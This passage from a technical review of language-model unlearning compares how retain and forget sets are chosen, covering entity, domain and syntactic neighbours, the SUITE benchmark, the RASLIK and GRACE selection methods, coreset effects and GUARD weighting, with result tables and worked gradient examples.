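While a model underwent gradient ascent on one group of questions with the same form, they also tracked the size of its gradient on other questions. The gradient grew faster on questions of that form than on questions of a different form. This evidence is limited because the damage depends on the direction of the gradients as well as their size. The gradient of the prediction loss also tends to grow as a model loses the correct answer, so a larger gradient may be a result of the damage rather than its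 cause. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives more direct support. It finds that sentences of the same form are closer to the forgotten ones, in both internal states and gradients, than sentences about the same person are.

### What happens when each type goes into the retain set

The type of neighbour that loses the most performance isn't necessarily the best one to retain. In the two-weight model, retaining the neighbour protected it but increased the error on the distant example. Chang and Lee therefore trained with each type of neighbour in turn and tested all three each time, again with forgetting scores between 0.65 and 0.75. The table shows the percentage of the original score that remained, averaged over the four methods.

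| Neighbours in the retain set | Retain loss | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactic neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| Entity | Cross-entropy | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Domain | Cross-entropy | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Syntactic | Cross-entropy | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| Entity | KL | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Domain | KL | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Syntactic | KL | 46% | 46% | 42% |

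Training on syntactic neighbours preserved them better than the average of the other two retain sets, by 14.7 points with cross-entropy and 7.35 points with KL divergence. It was also best or nearly best at preserving domain neighbours. For entity neighbours, it came first with KL divergence and second with cross-entropy, behind training on entity neighbours themselves.

Retaining domain neighbours, the usual choice, worked poorly. With cross-entropy, the model kept 45% of its score on domain neighbours, only slightly more than the 43% it kept without a retain set. With KL, retaining domain or entity neighbours didn't clearly protect anything. One possible reason is that a retain loss also makes forgetting harder, so the model needs stronger training to reach the same forgetting score, which can undo the benefit.

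The paper mentions no separate test questions within each type, so the model may have been tested on questions it trained on. That would favour whichever type was in the retain set. This overlap can't easily explain the whole result, because domain neighbours would have had the same advantage and they gained almost nothing.

Results also vary a lot around these averages. With gradient ascent and cross-entropy, the score on syntactic neighbours was 0.535 after training on syntactic neighbours and 0.239 after training on domain neighbours. With NPO and cross-entropy, the corresponding scores were 0.374 and 0.409, so training on domain neighbours worked better. Some of this variation may arise because the models were not matched exactly on forgetting. In the NPO comparison, the model trained on syntactic neighbours had forgotten more, with a forgetting score of 0.729 compared with 0.672. Training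 on syntactic neighbours protected that type best in six of the eight combinations of method and retain loss.

Even the best retain set preserved only about half of the original score, so none of the three types fully protected knowledge near the target. Chang and Lee note that they tested only the removal of knowledge about people, in two mid-sized models. Hazardous knowledge and copied text don't usually come as short questions containing a name, so it is unclear what their syntactic neighbours would be.

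### Linked topics or people of the same profession?

The entity neighbours so far were all people whose Wikipedia pages link to the forgotten person's page and are linked from it. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) objects that this rule misses obvious candidates. If a model must forget that the historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, it should still know about Florence. Varchi's page links to Florence, but the page on Florence doesn't link back, so the rule excludes the city.

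They therefore accept one-way links and call the result direct neighbours. Their indirect neighbours are people of the same profession, which makes them domain neighbours. They started from an existing collection about little-known people on Wikipedia, whom they consider more realistic subjects of a removal request than celebrities. For 20 of these people, they had 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions: 364 about direct neighbours, 1,144 about indirect neighbours and 293 on general knowledge. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on all of these and 738 test questions, so that the model would know the material before they tried to remove any of it.

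Each cell of the table gives a forgetting score followed by a retention score on the test questions, which cover both types of neighbour and general knowledge. Higher is better for both scores. Before unlearning, they were 0.30 and 0.73. The balanced set has equal numbers of direct and indirect neighbours, and the last column uses all 1,801 retain questions.

| Method | Direct | Indirect | Balanced | All |
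|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.78 |

Indirect neighbours gave better retention than direct ones with every method, though the difference was very large for GradDiff and negligible for DPO. But with the general questions included, the indirect set was also about twice as large (1,437 questions to 657), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of neighbour type from the effect of more data. GradDiff and NPO caused more forgetting with direct neighbours, while DPO caused more with indirect ones. Bushipaka and colleagues say they have no explanation for this inconsistency.

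They recommend a diverse retain set that combines several types of neighbour. Yet they also write that the balanced set failed to improve both scores, and the table shows that it never beat both single types on both forgetting and retention, whatever the method. With DPO, for example, the balanced set gave the best retention of the three, but the model forgot no more than it did with the direct set.

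The results for the full set support the recommendation somewhat better. GradDiff produced more forgetting at the same retention with the full set than with indirect neighbours alone, and each score for the other two methods changed by at most 0.03. However, the full set is also the largest, and in this experiment a larger retain set meant more training steps. Diversity may have helped, but these results don't separate its effect from that of more data and longer training.

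They could not test syntactic neighbours separately because their starting collection already fixed part of the retain set. They did ask the model that wrote the new questions to use a question form similar to the forget set's, and the average similarity by edit distance was 40%. By Chang and Lee's thresholds, that is on the border of counting as a different form.

### Pairing forget and retain examples

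Besides choosing neighbours, a developer has to decide which retain examples the model sees alongside which forget examples. Bushipaka and colleagues compared several arrangements:

- One-to-one: each pass through the data uses as many retain questions as forget questions, here 98 of each. The retain questions are either the same every time or a new random draw.
- Cyclic: each pass uses all 1,801 retain questions and repeats the forget questions until every retain question has a partner. The partners may be unrelated.
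- Per-entity: this also uses all the retain questions, but pairs each forget question only with neighbours of the same person. Varchi's birthplace, for instance, appears alongside Florence or other historians. General questions get a random partner.

The scores for forgetting and retention after four passes were as follows.

| Method | One-to-one, random | Cyclic | Per-entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.70 |
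| DPO | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

One-to-one training hardly changed the model, and Bushipaka and colleagues advise against it. Most of its disadvantage seems to come from shorter training, since the model saw 392 pairs in four passes, whereas the cyclic model saw 7,204. When they continued one-to-one training with DPO for 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, the model scored 0.79 and 0.78, forgetting more than the cyclic model and retaining about as much. Training that follows TOFU's rule of at most one retain example for each forget example can therefore still give good results, provided that it lasts long enough and draws new retain examples on each pass.

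The comparison between cyclic and per-entity pairing is fairer, because both use the same data for the same number of steps. Per-entity pairing raised DPO's forgetting from 0.70 to 0.82 with almost no loss of retention. It made little difference to NPO. With GradDiff it reduced forgetting but improved retention, so whether it helped depends on which the developer values more.

Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that related pairs make the training signal more consistent from one step to the next, but they have not tested this. A related explanation, based on the gradient approximation, is that when the forget and retain examples in a step concern the same person, the retain part can cancel the harmful part of the update immediately. With unrelated pairs, the update first damages knowledge of Florence, and the model has to recover it when Florence next comes up. Per-entity pairing requires knowing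 which retain examples belong to which target, which is easy for a list of people but much harder when topics overlap.

### A retain set graded by distance

When a model must forget a whole person, all the neighbours are about someone or something else. Often only part of a subject has to go, and then the closest neighbours are other facts about the same subject. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a collection called SUITE for such cases. One of its four topics is the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which a US space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The model should forget the disaster but still know about the shuttle, other space missions and everything else. SUITE has four kinds of retain question:

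- Semantic questions fall into 16 tiers at increasing distance from the topic. Tier 0 is about the shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move on to similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia, and then to more distant ones, such as other accidents.
- Syntactic questions copy the form of a forget question. "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" has a counterpart about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.
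- Lexical questions use a word from the topic with another meaning. One asks for the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor.
- General questions are about unrelated matters, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

Training uses half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10, half of the syntactic and lexical questions, and a third of the general ones. The test uses the rest of these questions and all of tiers 11 to 15, so it also shows whether protection extends to topics absent from the retain set.

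The forget set covers 25 facts about the disaster. Training uses direct questions, which name the topic and ask for the fact, and reverse questions, which state the fact and ask for the topic. The test adds indirect questions, which only hint at the topic, and many rewordings of every question. The main forgetting measure is the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still reveals in response to at least one test question, so each fact is worth 4 percentage points.

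### What better training data can achieve

To test how much the data matters, Peleg and colleagues used the same methods to train models on SUITE and on a narrower set modelled on the historical questions of Singh and colleagues. The narrower set's forget questions are all direct, and its retain questions come only from tiers 1 to 5, leaving out tier 0 and tiers 6 to 10. It has no reverse, syntactic, lexical or general questions.

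The narrow set looked more effective than it was when tested on its own questions. After GradDiff, a Llama model with 3 billion weights revealed none of the removed facts in reply to direct questions. Its accuracy rose from 27.7% to 44.9% on rewordings of the retained questions it had trained on, but fell from 36.0% to 13.6% on new questions from the same tiers. The gap was larger with NPO, where accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on the reworded questions and fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on the new ones. Both methods used cross-entropy as the retain loss, which teaches the model the retained answers. Methods that matched the original model's outputs or internal states didn't show this false improvement.

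The next table compares the two training sets on the full SUITE test. JensUn is the Jensen–Shannon method of Singh and colleagues, and JensUn++ is a new version by Peleg and colleagues that trains the model to give a proper refusal. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. The original model revealed all the facts and answered 51.1% of the retained questions correctly.

| Method | Facts still revealed, narrow set | Facts still revealed, SUITE | Retention, narrow set | Retention, SUITE |
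|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

With SUITE, GradDiff went from the worst retention of any method to within six points of the original model, while also forgetting more. In this experiment, the choice of data made as much difference as the choice of method. The two exceptions were NPO, which forgot far more with SUITE but lost a point of retention, and RMU, which still revealed every fact in some form. The RMU-trained model usually failed to answer direct questions about the disaster, but when a question stated the fact and asked for the topic, it answered correctly for 96% of the facts.

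These gains did not come from the retain set alone, because the forget data changed at the same time. NPO's large improvement in forgetting, for example, probably owes a lot to the reverse questions added to the forget set. After training on the narrow set, the NPO model revealed 28% of the facts in reply to direct and indirect questions but 92% in reply to reverse ones, which it had not been trained on. Adding reverse questions to the forget set would be the obvious remedy whatever the retain set contained.

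Peleg and colleagues tuned each method separately for each set, so the training settings differed too. With SUITE, GradDiff's learning rate was ten times smaller, and the retain loss had twice as much weight relative to the forget loss. A lower learning rate means smaller updates, which usually do less damage. Peleg and colleagues also tried GradDiff on SUITE with twice that learning rate and equal weights on the two losses. Retention was then 39.7%, still far above the 23.8% with the narrow set. But the learning rate remained five times smaller than with the narrow set, so part of the gain may come from the smaller updates.

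Pairing also mattered. SUITE matches each syntactic question with the forget question it copies, and gives other retain questions the same format as their partners, such as a blank to fill in. Without pairing, the model trained with GradDiff revealed 40% of the facts instead of 4%, which is worse than its result with the narrow set. Its retention stayed about the same, at 46.2%. Models trained with NPO, PDU and JensUn also forgot less without pairing, and their retention showed no consistent change. This fits the hard-negative argument that when the forget and retain examples in a step look alike, the model has to use their content rather than their format to decide when to withhold an answer.

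### The word "Challenger"

After training on the narrow set, some models had learned to react to a word instead of a topic. Peleg and colleagues asked them ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which American company makes the car of that name. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When "challenger" was lowercase, it gave plausible answers, although many were wrong. The JensUn model, which was trained to reply "No idea", included the word "No" in six of its ten answers, and in two when the word was lowercase.

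The narrow set explains this behaviour. The word "Challenger" appeared throughout its forget set and nowhere in its retain set, so a model could reduce both losses by treating the word itself as the thing to avoid. A retain set therefore needs examples that share the forget set's conspicuous features, including single words, so that those features no longer predict what the model should withhold.

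Dedicated lexical questions may not be necessary for this. Peleg and colleagues removed one kind of retain question at a time from JensUn++'s training data and kept the amount of training constant:

| Removed from the retain set | Overall retention | Syntactic questions | Lexical questions | Tiers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% | 32% | 62% | 34.4% |
| Syntactic questions | 48.5% | 30% | 64% | 30.8% |
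| Lexical questions | 49.5% | 31% | 68% | 32.4% |
| General questions | 50.0% | 33% | 66% | 32.8% |

Accuracy on lexical test questions was higher without the lexical questions in the retain set. Peleg and colleagues suggest that tier 0 already serves the same purpose, because its questions about the shuttle also contain the word "Challenger". Removing the syntactic questions reduced overall accuracy the most, which agrees with Chang and Lee's main result. But the differences are small, and most of that loss was on semantic questions rather than syntactic ones. JensUn++ also preserves behaviour better than most methods, so a more damaging method might depend more on each kind of question.

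Tier 0 remained the hardest to protect even when the retain set included it. Peleg and colleagues had the 3-billion-weight model forget all four SUITE topics one after another. With GradDiff, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 17.3% on tier 0, from 42.5% to 37.2% on tiers 1 to 10, and from 57.2% to 47.0% on tiers 11 to 15, which were absent from training. Accuracy fell more on these distant tiers than on tiers 1 to 10, presumably because the retain set contained no examples from the distant tiers. JensUn++ reduced the losses to 5.3 points on tier 0 and 2.6 points on tiers 11 to 15.

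Another language model proposed the tiers and people corrected them, so their order reflects how related the topics seem, not how much their gradients overlap in the model being trained to forget. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a developer with a single model to change could ask that model for related topics instead.

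## Do selected retain sets beat random ones?

The experiments so far started with a forget set and a pool of suitable retain examples. In practice, a developer may have neither. For example, a user might report that a model recited a passage of Harry Potter. The developer then has a few unwanted outputs and a large mixed corpus, and must search the corpus for both the examples to forget and the examples to retain.

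Two methods from 2026, RASLIK and GRACE, use the model's own gradients to choose the retain set. The obvious alternative is to draw it at random from the rest of the corpus, which takes almost no computation, so selection is only worthwhile if it gives better results.

### RASLIK: retain what has the opposite gradient

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, introduced RASLIK, which works in four steps:

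1. Compute the gradient of the prediction loss on the unwanted output and on every example in the corpus.
2. Compress each gradient into a "sketch". This means taking its inner product with 65,536 random vectors of +1s and −1s, shuffling the results in a fixed order and scaling them to length 1.
3. Take the inner product of each example's sketch with the sketch of the unwanted output, which approximates the cosine similarity of the two gradients.
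4. Put the examples with the highest similarity into the forget set and those with the lowest into the retain set.

Compressing the gradients makes the search practical, cutting the time to search 52,000 examples from 6,480 seconds to 42, though a search by similarity of meaning took only 6 seconds. Liu and colleagues also argue that the small random errors this introduces improve the selection, because they stop it from depending on tiny differences near the cut-off. But they compare compressed and uncompressed gradients only on speed, which doesn't test this argument.

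Suppose the gradient for the unwanted output is (1, 2, 2), and the corpus contains example A with gradient (5, 1, 1) and example B with gradient (3, −3, −3). A's gradient has an inner product of 9 and a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the unwanted output's gradient, while B's has −9 and −0.58, so RASLIK ranks B above A for the retain set.

Gradient ascent on the unwanted output moves the weights along (1, 2, 2). This raises the loss on A by about 9 times the step size and lowers the loss on B by the same amount, so B needs no protection from this step. Ordinary training on B moves the weights along (−3, 3, 3), which raises the loss on the unwanted output. Retaining B therefore helps the model forget, while retaining A would hinder forgetting. A retain set of examples like B should help forgetting more than it protects the knowledge most at risk.

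### A comparison with random retain examples

Liu and colleagues tested RASLIK on three mixed collections. Howdy-Alpaca contains 52,000 ordinary instructions and 5,000 altered ones that begin with "Howdy!" and are answered with science fiction. Virtual-Alpaca mixes 2,000 questions about an invented world with 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the third collection mixes TOFU's 4,000 questions with 22,000 ordinary instructions. Liu and colleagues first trained OLMo 2 (7 billion weights) and Pythia (2.8 billion) on the collections, then applied gradient ascent with either cross-entropy or KL divergence as the retain loss.

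The paper includes a random retain baseline, RASLIK-F, which combines RASLIK's forget set with a randomly drawn retain set. One sentence in the paper describes the forget set as the random one, but the results table's caption and the appendix both describe it as the retain set.

Each cell below gives the word overlap with reference answers, first on the material to forget (lower is better) and then on ordinary instructions (higher is better).

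| Collection and model | Cross-entropy, random | Cross-entropy, RASLIK | KL, random | KL, RASLIK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howdy, OLMo | 0.290 / 0.511 | 0.272 / 0.555 | 0.265 / 0.561 | 0.246 / 0.572 |
| Howdy, Pythia | 0.086 / 0.165 | 0.084 / 0.166 | 0.137 / 0.201 | 0.117 / 0.186 |
| Virtual, OLMo | 0.199 / 0.299 | 0.176 / 0.272 | 0.150 / 0.277 | 0.139 / 0.251 |
| Virtual, Pythia | 0.153 / 0.470 | 0.098 / 0.476 | 0.141 / 0.204 | 0.160 / 0.247 |
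| TOFU, OLMo | 0.46 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.43 |
| TOFU, Pythia | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.31 |

RASLIK's retain set gave better forgetting in ten of the twelve comparisons and better retention in eight. It improved both scores in six comparisons, though in one of them by almost nothing, and in the other six it improved one score and worsened the other. Forgetting improved more often than retention, as the example with A and B would suggest.

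Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of retain set matters. They rely mainly on a single measure of how far a method is from perfect forgetting and retention, adjusted for how the two scores vary together across methods. RASLIK does better on this measure in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though the difference is sometimes as small as 90.915 versus 90.937.

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because results vary between runs. For Pythia on Howdy-Alpaca with cross-entropy, with both sets drawn at random from correctly labelled data, retention was 0.207 in one of the paper's tables and 0.147 in another. That gap of 0.06 is larger than all but one of the differences in retention above, and the exception favours the random set.

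The random baseline also had an advantage that a real developer would lack, because it drew only from examples labelled as ordinary and so couldn't include unwanted material by mistake. The results suggest that opposite examples may improve forgetting somewhat, but don't establish that they reliably improve retention.

### GRACE: retain a representative sample

*GRACE* objects that RASLIK scores each example separately. Ten examples with nearly the same gradient can all rank highly even though each adds little to the others, and an example unlike the forget set may not help preserve anything.

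GRACE starts from a few seed examples of the unwanted behaviour and averages their compressed gradients into a forget direction. The examples whose gradients are most similar to this direction form a pool four times the size of the forget set. GRACE chooses the forget set from this pool and excludes the whole pool from the retain candidates.

For each remaining candidate with gradient *g*, GRACE removes the part that lies along the forget direction:

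*g*⊥ = *g* − ( ⟨*g*, *g*f⟩ / ‖*g*f‖² ) × *g*f

Take the forget direction (1, 2, 2) again, whose squared length is 9. For example A, the inner product is 9, so the fraction is 1:

(5, 1, 1) − 1 × (1, 2, 2) = (4, −1, −1)

The result has an inner product of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 with the forget direction. For example B, the fraction is −1:

(3, −3, −3) + 1 × (1, 2, 2) = (4, −1, −1)

The two results are identical. RASLIK would rank A and B near opposite ends, but once both are candidates, GRACE treats them the same because it ignores how each relates to the forget direction and compares only what remains.

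GRACE then divides the projected gradients into clusters, so that a common type of text doesn't crowd out the rest, and picks ten examples from each. It picks them using orthogonal matching pursuit, which approximates a target vector, here the cluster's average, with a few others. The procedure picks the candidate that best matches the target, subtracts the part of the target that the picks so far can reproduce, and repeats with what is left.

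Suppose the target is (2, 2) and the candidates are (2, 1), (2, 0.9) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarities to the target are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.71, so the procedure picks (2, 1) first. It then subtracts the best-fitting multiple of (2, 1), which is 1.2, from the target, leaving (−0.4, 0.8). The near-duplicate (2, 0.9) has almost no similarity to this remainder, while (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.89, so the procedure picks (0, 1) second. A ranking by similarity to the original target would have put (0, 1) last.

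The projection affects only which examples GRACE selects. If GRACE picks A, the model trains on A's full gradient of (5, 1, 1), and each step on A makes the unwanted output slightly more likely. An example can be closely aligned with the forget direction and still be selected, although the developers write that the projection structurally excludes forget-aligned content. Excluding such examples from the initial pool is the more direct safeguard.

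### How GRACE performed

The developers built two test collections. In the first, they hid 100 passages of Harry Potter text from MUSE among the roughly 15,000 general instructions of Dolly-15k. In the second, they hid 200 biology items from WMDP, rewritten as questions with free-form answers, among 20,000 medical instructions. They gave GRACE 10 and 20 of the hidden items as seeds, and it selected retain sets of 100 and 200 examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on each collection, then ran unlearning with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference copy.

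The experiment compared GRACE with two other methods, RASLIK and a search by text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For the retain set, the embedding search takes the texts least similar in meaning to the seeds. The experiment didn't include a randomly chosen retain set, so it can't show whether GRACE is better than a random draw.

The table shows how useful the models were after unlearning, averaged over the two collections. The score, from 0 to 1, combines word overlap, answer probability and similarity of meaning on held-out questions. Before unlearning, Llama scored 0.68 on the biology collection and 0.67 on the Harry Potter one, and Qwen scored 0.60 and 0.56.

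| Algorithm | Llama, embeddings | Llama, RASLIK | Llama, GRACE | Qwen, embeddings | Qwen, RASLIK | Qwen, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| SimNPO | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.390 | 0.450 |
| NPO | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.460 | 0.445 | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| RMU | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.305 |

GRACE beat RASLIK in all eight combinations and embeddings in six. The gains were largest with GradDiff, the most damaging forget loss here, and small with RMU. The reported standard deviations match the spread between the two collections, so they don't measure how much repeated runs would differ.

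Forgetting scores were nearly the same for all three selection methods, ranging from 0.950 to 1.000 and differing by at most 0.012 within an algorithm. A language model judge ranked GRACE best for the quality of retained answers, but found that models trained on the embedding search's sets revealed less of the removed material.

GRACE's advantage on questions like those in its corpus didn't extend consistently to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The embedding search had the highest MMLU score in ten of the 16 combinations of algorithm, model and collection, GRACE in six and RASLIK in none. With SimNPO on the biology collection, for example, Llama scored 47.8% using embeddings, 35.9% using GRACE and 24.7% using RASLIK, compared with 52.7% before unlearning.

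These comparisons also mix the effects of the two sets, because each method selects its own forget set. A further experiment with Llama and SimNPO separates them by exchanging the sets:

| Forget set from | Retain set from | Usefulness, biology | Usefulness, Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |

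With the forget set fixed, replacing RASLIK's retain set with GRACE's raised usefulness by 0.01 to 0.07, while forgetting stayed between 0.95 and 0.98. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of retain examples matters. But RASLIK's set is deliberately unrepresentative, so GRACE may do well simply because its set is representative, as a random draw would also be on average.

Results from removing parts of GRACE agree with this. Removing clustering didn't change the SimNPO scores, and it lowered usefulness by 0.01 to 0.02 with RMU. Removing the projection lowered SimNPO's forgetting from 0.95 to 0.91 on biology and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter, but raised usefulness by 0.01 on each. The projection seems to help forgetting more than retention.

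### Why avoid examples that resemble the forget set?

RASLIK's advice seems to contradict the case for retaining syntactic and semantic neighbours. It also conflicts with adversarial selection, which selects the examples that removal damages most and would therefore choose A over B. This is partly because the methods start from different information.

Researchers who retain neighbours know exactly what they want to remove, so they can include a question about Emma Watson, knowing it isn't about J. K. Rowling. In a mixed corpus without labels, however, an example that closely resembles the request may be unwanted material that the search missed. GRACE with Llama missed 48 of the 90 hidden Harry Potter passages. A rule that retained the closest remaining examples would tend to select these passages and train the model to keep them.

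This is a good reason not to retain the nearest examples automatically, but it isn't a reason to prefer opposite ones. If a developer drew 100 retain examples at random from a corpus of about 15,000 that still contained 48 unwanted passages, the retain set would contain about 0.3 unwanted passages on average. Random sampling is riskier when the unwanted material is common. It makes up about 9% of Howdy-Alpaca, so 2,000 examples drawn at random from the whole corpus would include about 175 unwanted ones.

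The two lines of work also used different tests. Chang and Lee looked for damage to the model's answers on questions near the forget set, while Liu and colleagues measured retention on ordinary instructions. A model trained with a retain set of opposite or distant examples can do well on ordinary instructions and still lose knowledge related to the forget set.

A developer can combine the two approaches by first searching for unwanted material and then having someone check the nearest remaining examples. The clearly harmless ones can go into the retain set as neighbours, and the doubtful ones can stay out of both sets.

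### Why RMU used general Wikipedia text

When Li and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of their specialist retain sets. They chose it because they found that their method performed better when the retain text clearly differed in content from the forget text. In an early version of the paper, they called the method CUT and computed the direction for forget text from keywords instead of picking it at random, but CUT has the same kind of retain loss as RMU.

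Related retain text may have worked less well because RMU's two losses pull hidden states in opposite directions. If the forget and retain texts discuss viruses in similar terms, the losses conflict on similar inputs, so the model either forgets less or has to learn a finer distinction between them.

With Wikipedia text as the retain set, Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion weights, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept most of its accuracy in college biology and computer science, but its scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed material. Li and colleagues explain that with this retain set, the method can't precisely separate what to remove from what to keep. They released the unused specialist sets for methods that might make better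 use of them.

Later work on RMU differs in its choice of retain set. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) kept WikiText. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry on removing factual knowledge, replaced it with the task's own retain set and reports that RMU remained effective. In the experiment by Peleg and colleagues, closer retain data also didn't weaken RMU's forgetting. The share of facts the model revealed in response to direct and indirect questions fell from 80% with the narrow training set to 68% with SUITE, though the forget data changed too. Li and colleagues' choice suited their method and broad target, but it doesn't establish a general rule against related retain text.

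### Does selection matter for the forget set?

A small random sample of the forget set can work very well. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept a random 5% of the forget set on WMDP and MUSE and trained for longer. The table gives their results for Zephyr on WMDP, averaged over five random draws. Each cell shows accuracy on the hazardous questions (lower is better), followed by MMLU accuracy. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.7% on hazardous biology, 44.5% on cybersecurity and 58.5% on MMLU.

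| Algorithm and subject | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 30.5% / 57.5% | 28.0% / 56.7% |
| NPO, biology | 25.9% / 52.2% | 27.5% / 54.1% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 26.4% / 57.9% | 26.7% / 57.9% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 31.8% / 56.8% | 32.8% / 57.2% |

RMU normally makes one pass through the full forget set, but with 1% of the data it needed more than 70 passes to match the usual result. Pal and colleagues also tried three ways of selecting the 5%: by the size of an example's gradient, its distance from the centre of its cluster, and signs that the model had memorised it. None was more than marginally better than random selection, and most differences were within the variation between random draws.

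To explain this, Pal and colleagues had a language model extract the words most relevant to the hazardous subject from the small forget set. Training on those words alone produced most of the forgetting. If a few recurring terms cause most of the effect, almost any sample that contains them will work. But when they later trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, the removed knowledge sometimes returned faster after unlearning with the small sets than with the full forget set.

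Pal and colleagues sampled from text that was all relevant to the request, so their result doesn't mean that a developer can pick a forget set at random from a mixed corpus. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Pythia on Howdy-Alpaca, the forget set had to contain enough relevant material, but it could also include unrelated examples. When they drew the forget set at random from the whole collection, a classifier put the average probability that the model's replies to "Howdy!" were not science fiction at 0.449. With a correctly labelled forget set, this rose to 0.995, and it was still 0.988 when unrelated examples replaced half of that set.

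*What to Forget in Unlearning?* shows a harder case with CleanSlate, a benchmark in which someone asks that a model stop reproducing a song or book but doesn't know which passages, quotations and near-copies in the training corpus are responsible. Forget sets found by searching for similar wording or exact matches often suppressed the text only weakly. Those found by a search that accounted for how the benchmark would test the model suppressed it almost completely, but also damaged other content and, in some models, general abilities. A poorly chosen forget set can thus cause damage that the retain set has to repair.

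A developer who already has both sets can instead give some forget examples less influence. In *GUARD*, Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compute the inner product *a* between each forget example's gradient and the average gradient of the retain set. A high value means that gradient ascent on the example would do more damage to retained knowledge, so the example gets a lower weight:

weight of example *i* = n × exp(−*a*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−*a*ⱼ/τ)

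Here n is the number of forget examples, the sum runs over all of them, and τ (tau) controls how much the weights can differ. If two examples have inner products of 0.03 and 0, and τ = 0.03, their weights are about 0.54 and 1.46.

Adding GUARD's weights to NPO when Llama 2 7B unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors raised word overlap on retained answers from 78.5% to 89.3%, while overlap on forgotten answers fell slightly, from 35.2% to 33.8%. Niu and colleagues also computed the weights from only a fifth of the retain set. The model then lost 17.8 points of retained overlap for every 100 points of forgotten overlap it lost, compared with 14.3 with the full retain set and 31.7 with unweighted NPO. GUARD needs only an estimate of the average retain gradient, so it depends less on which retain examples the developer has.

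### What these benchmarks can measure

If a random 5% of the forget set gives the same score as all of it, that score can't distinguish a carefully selected forget set from an ordinary one. Pal and colleagues suspect that examples in WMDP and MUSE overlap so much that they are easier to unlearn than varied material. The GRACE experiments have a similar limitation, since nearly every combination of selection method and algorithm produced almost complete forgetting.

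The main difficulty with the retain set is where the tests measure damage. Hiding Harry Potter passages among general instructions makes it easy to count how many a search finds. But few of those instructions are closely related to the novels, and the fan encyclopaedia that MUSE provides for this purpose is not in the mixture. Hiding biology items among medical questions makes a more realistic test. On that collection, with NPO, the embedding search left Llama more useful than GRACE did, at 0.59 compared with 0.51. The best selection method may therefore depend on how much of the corpus is related to the request.

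A fair test of retain selection would hold the forget set fixed, tune each model to the same degree of forgetting, and compare the selected set with several random draws of the same size. It would also measure how well each model retains knowledge close to the removed material and far from it. Pal and colleagues repeated their random draws for the forget set, but neither RASLIK nor GRACE has had such a test for the retain set.

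## What does adversarial selection of retain examples add?

The methods described so far choose the retain set before unlearning starts. But which examples are most damaged can change during training, because restoring one example may disturb another. Adversarial selection repeats the search for the most damaged examples as training proceeds. Bui and colleagues proposed it for image generators, and the most direct tests of it also use image generators.

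### A search inside training

They treat concept erasure as a problem with two levels:

min over new weights, max over *a* in R: ‖ε′(*e*) − ε(*n*)‖² + λ × ‖ε′(*a*) − ε(*a*)‖²

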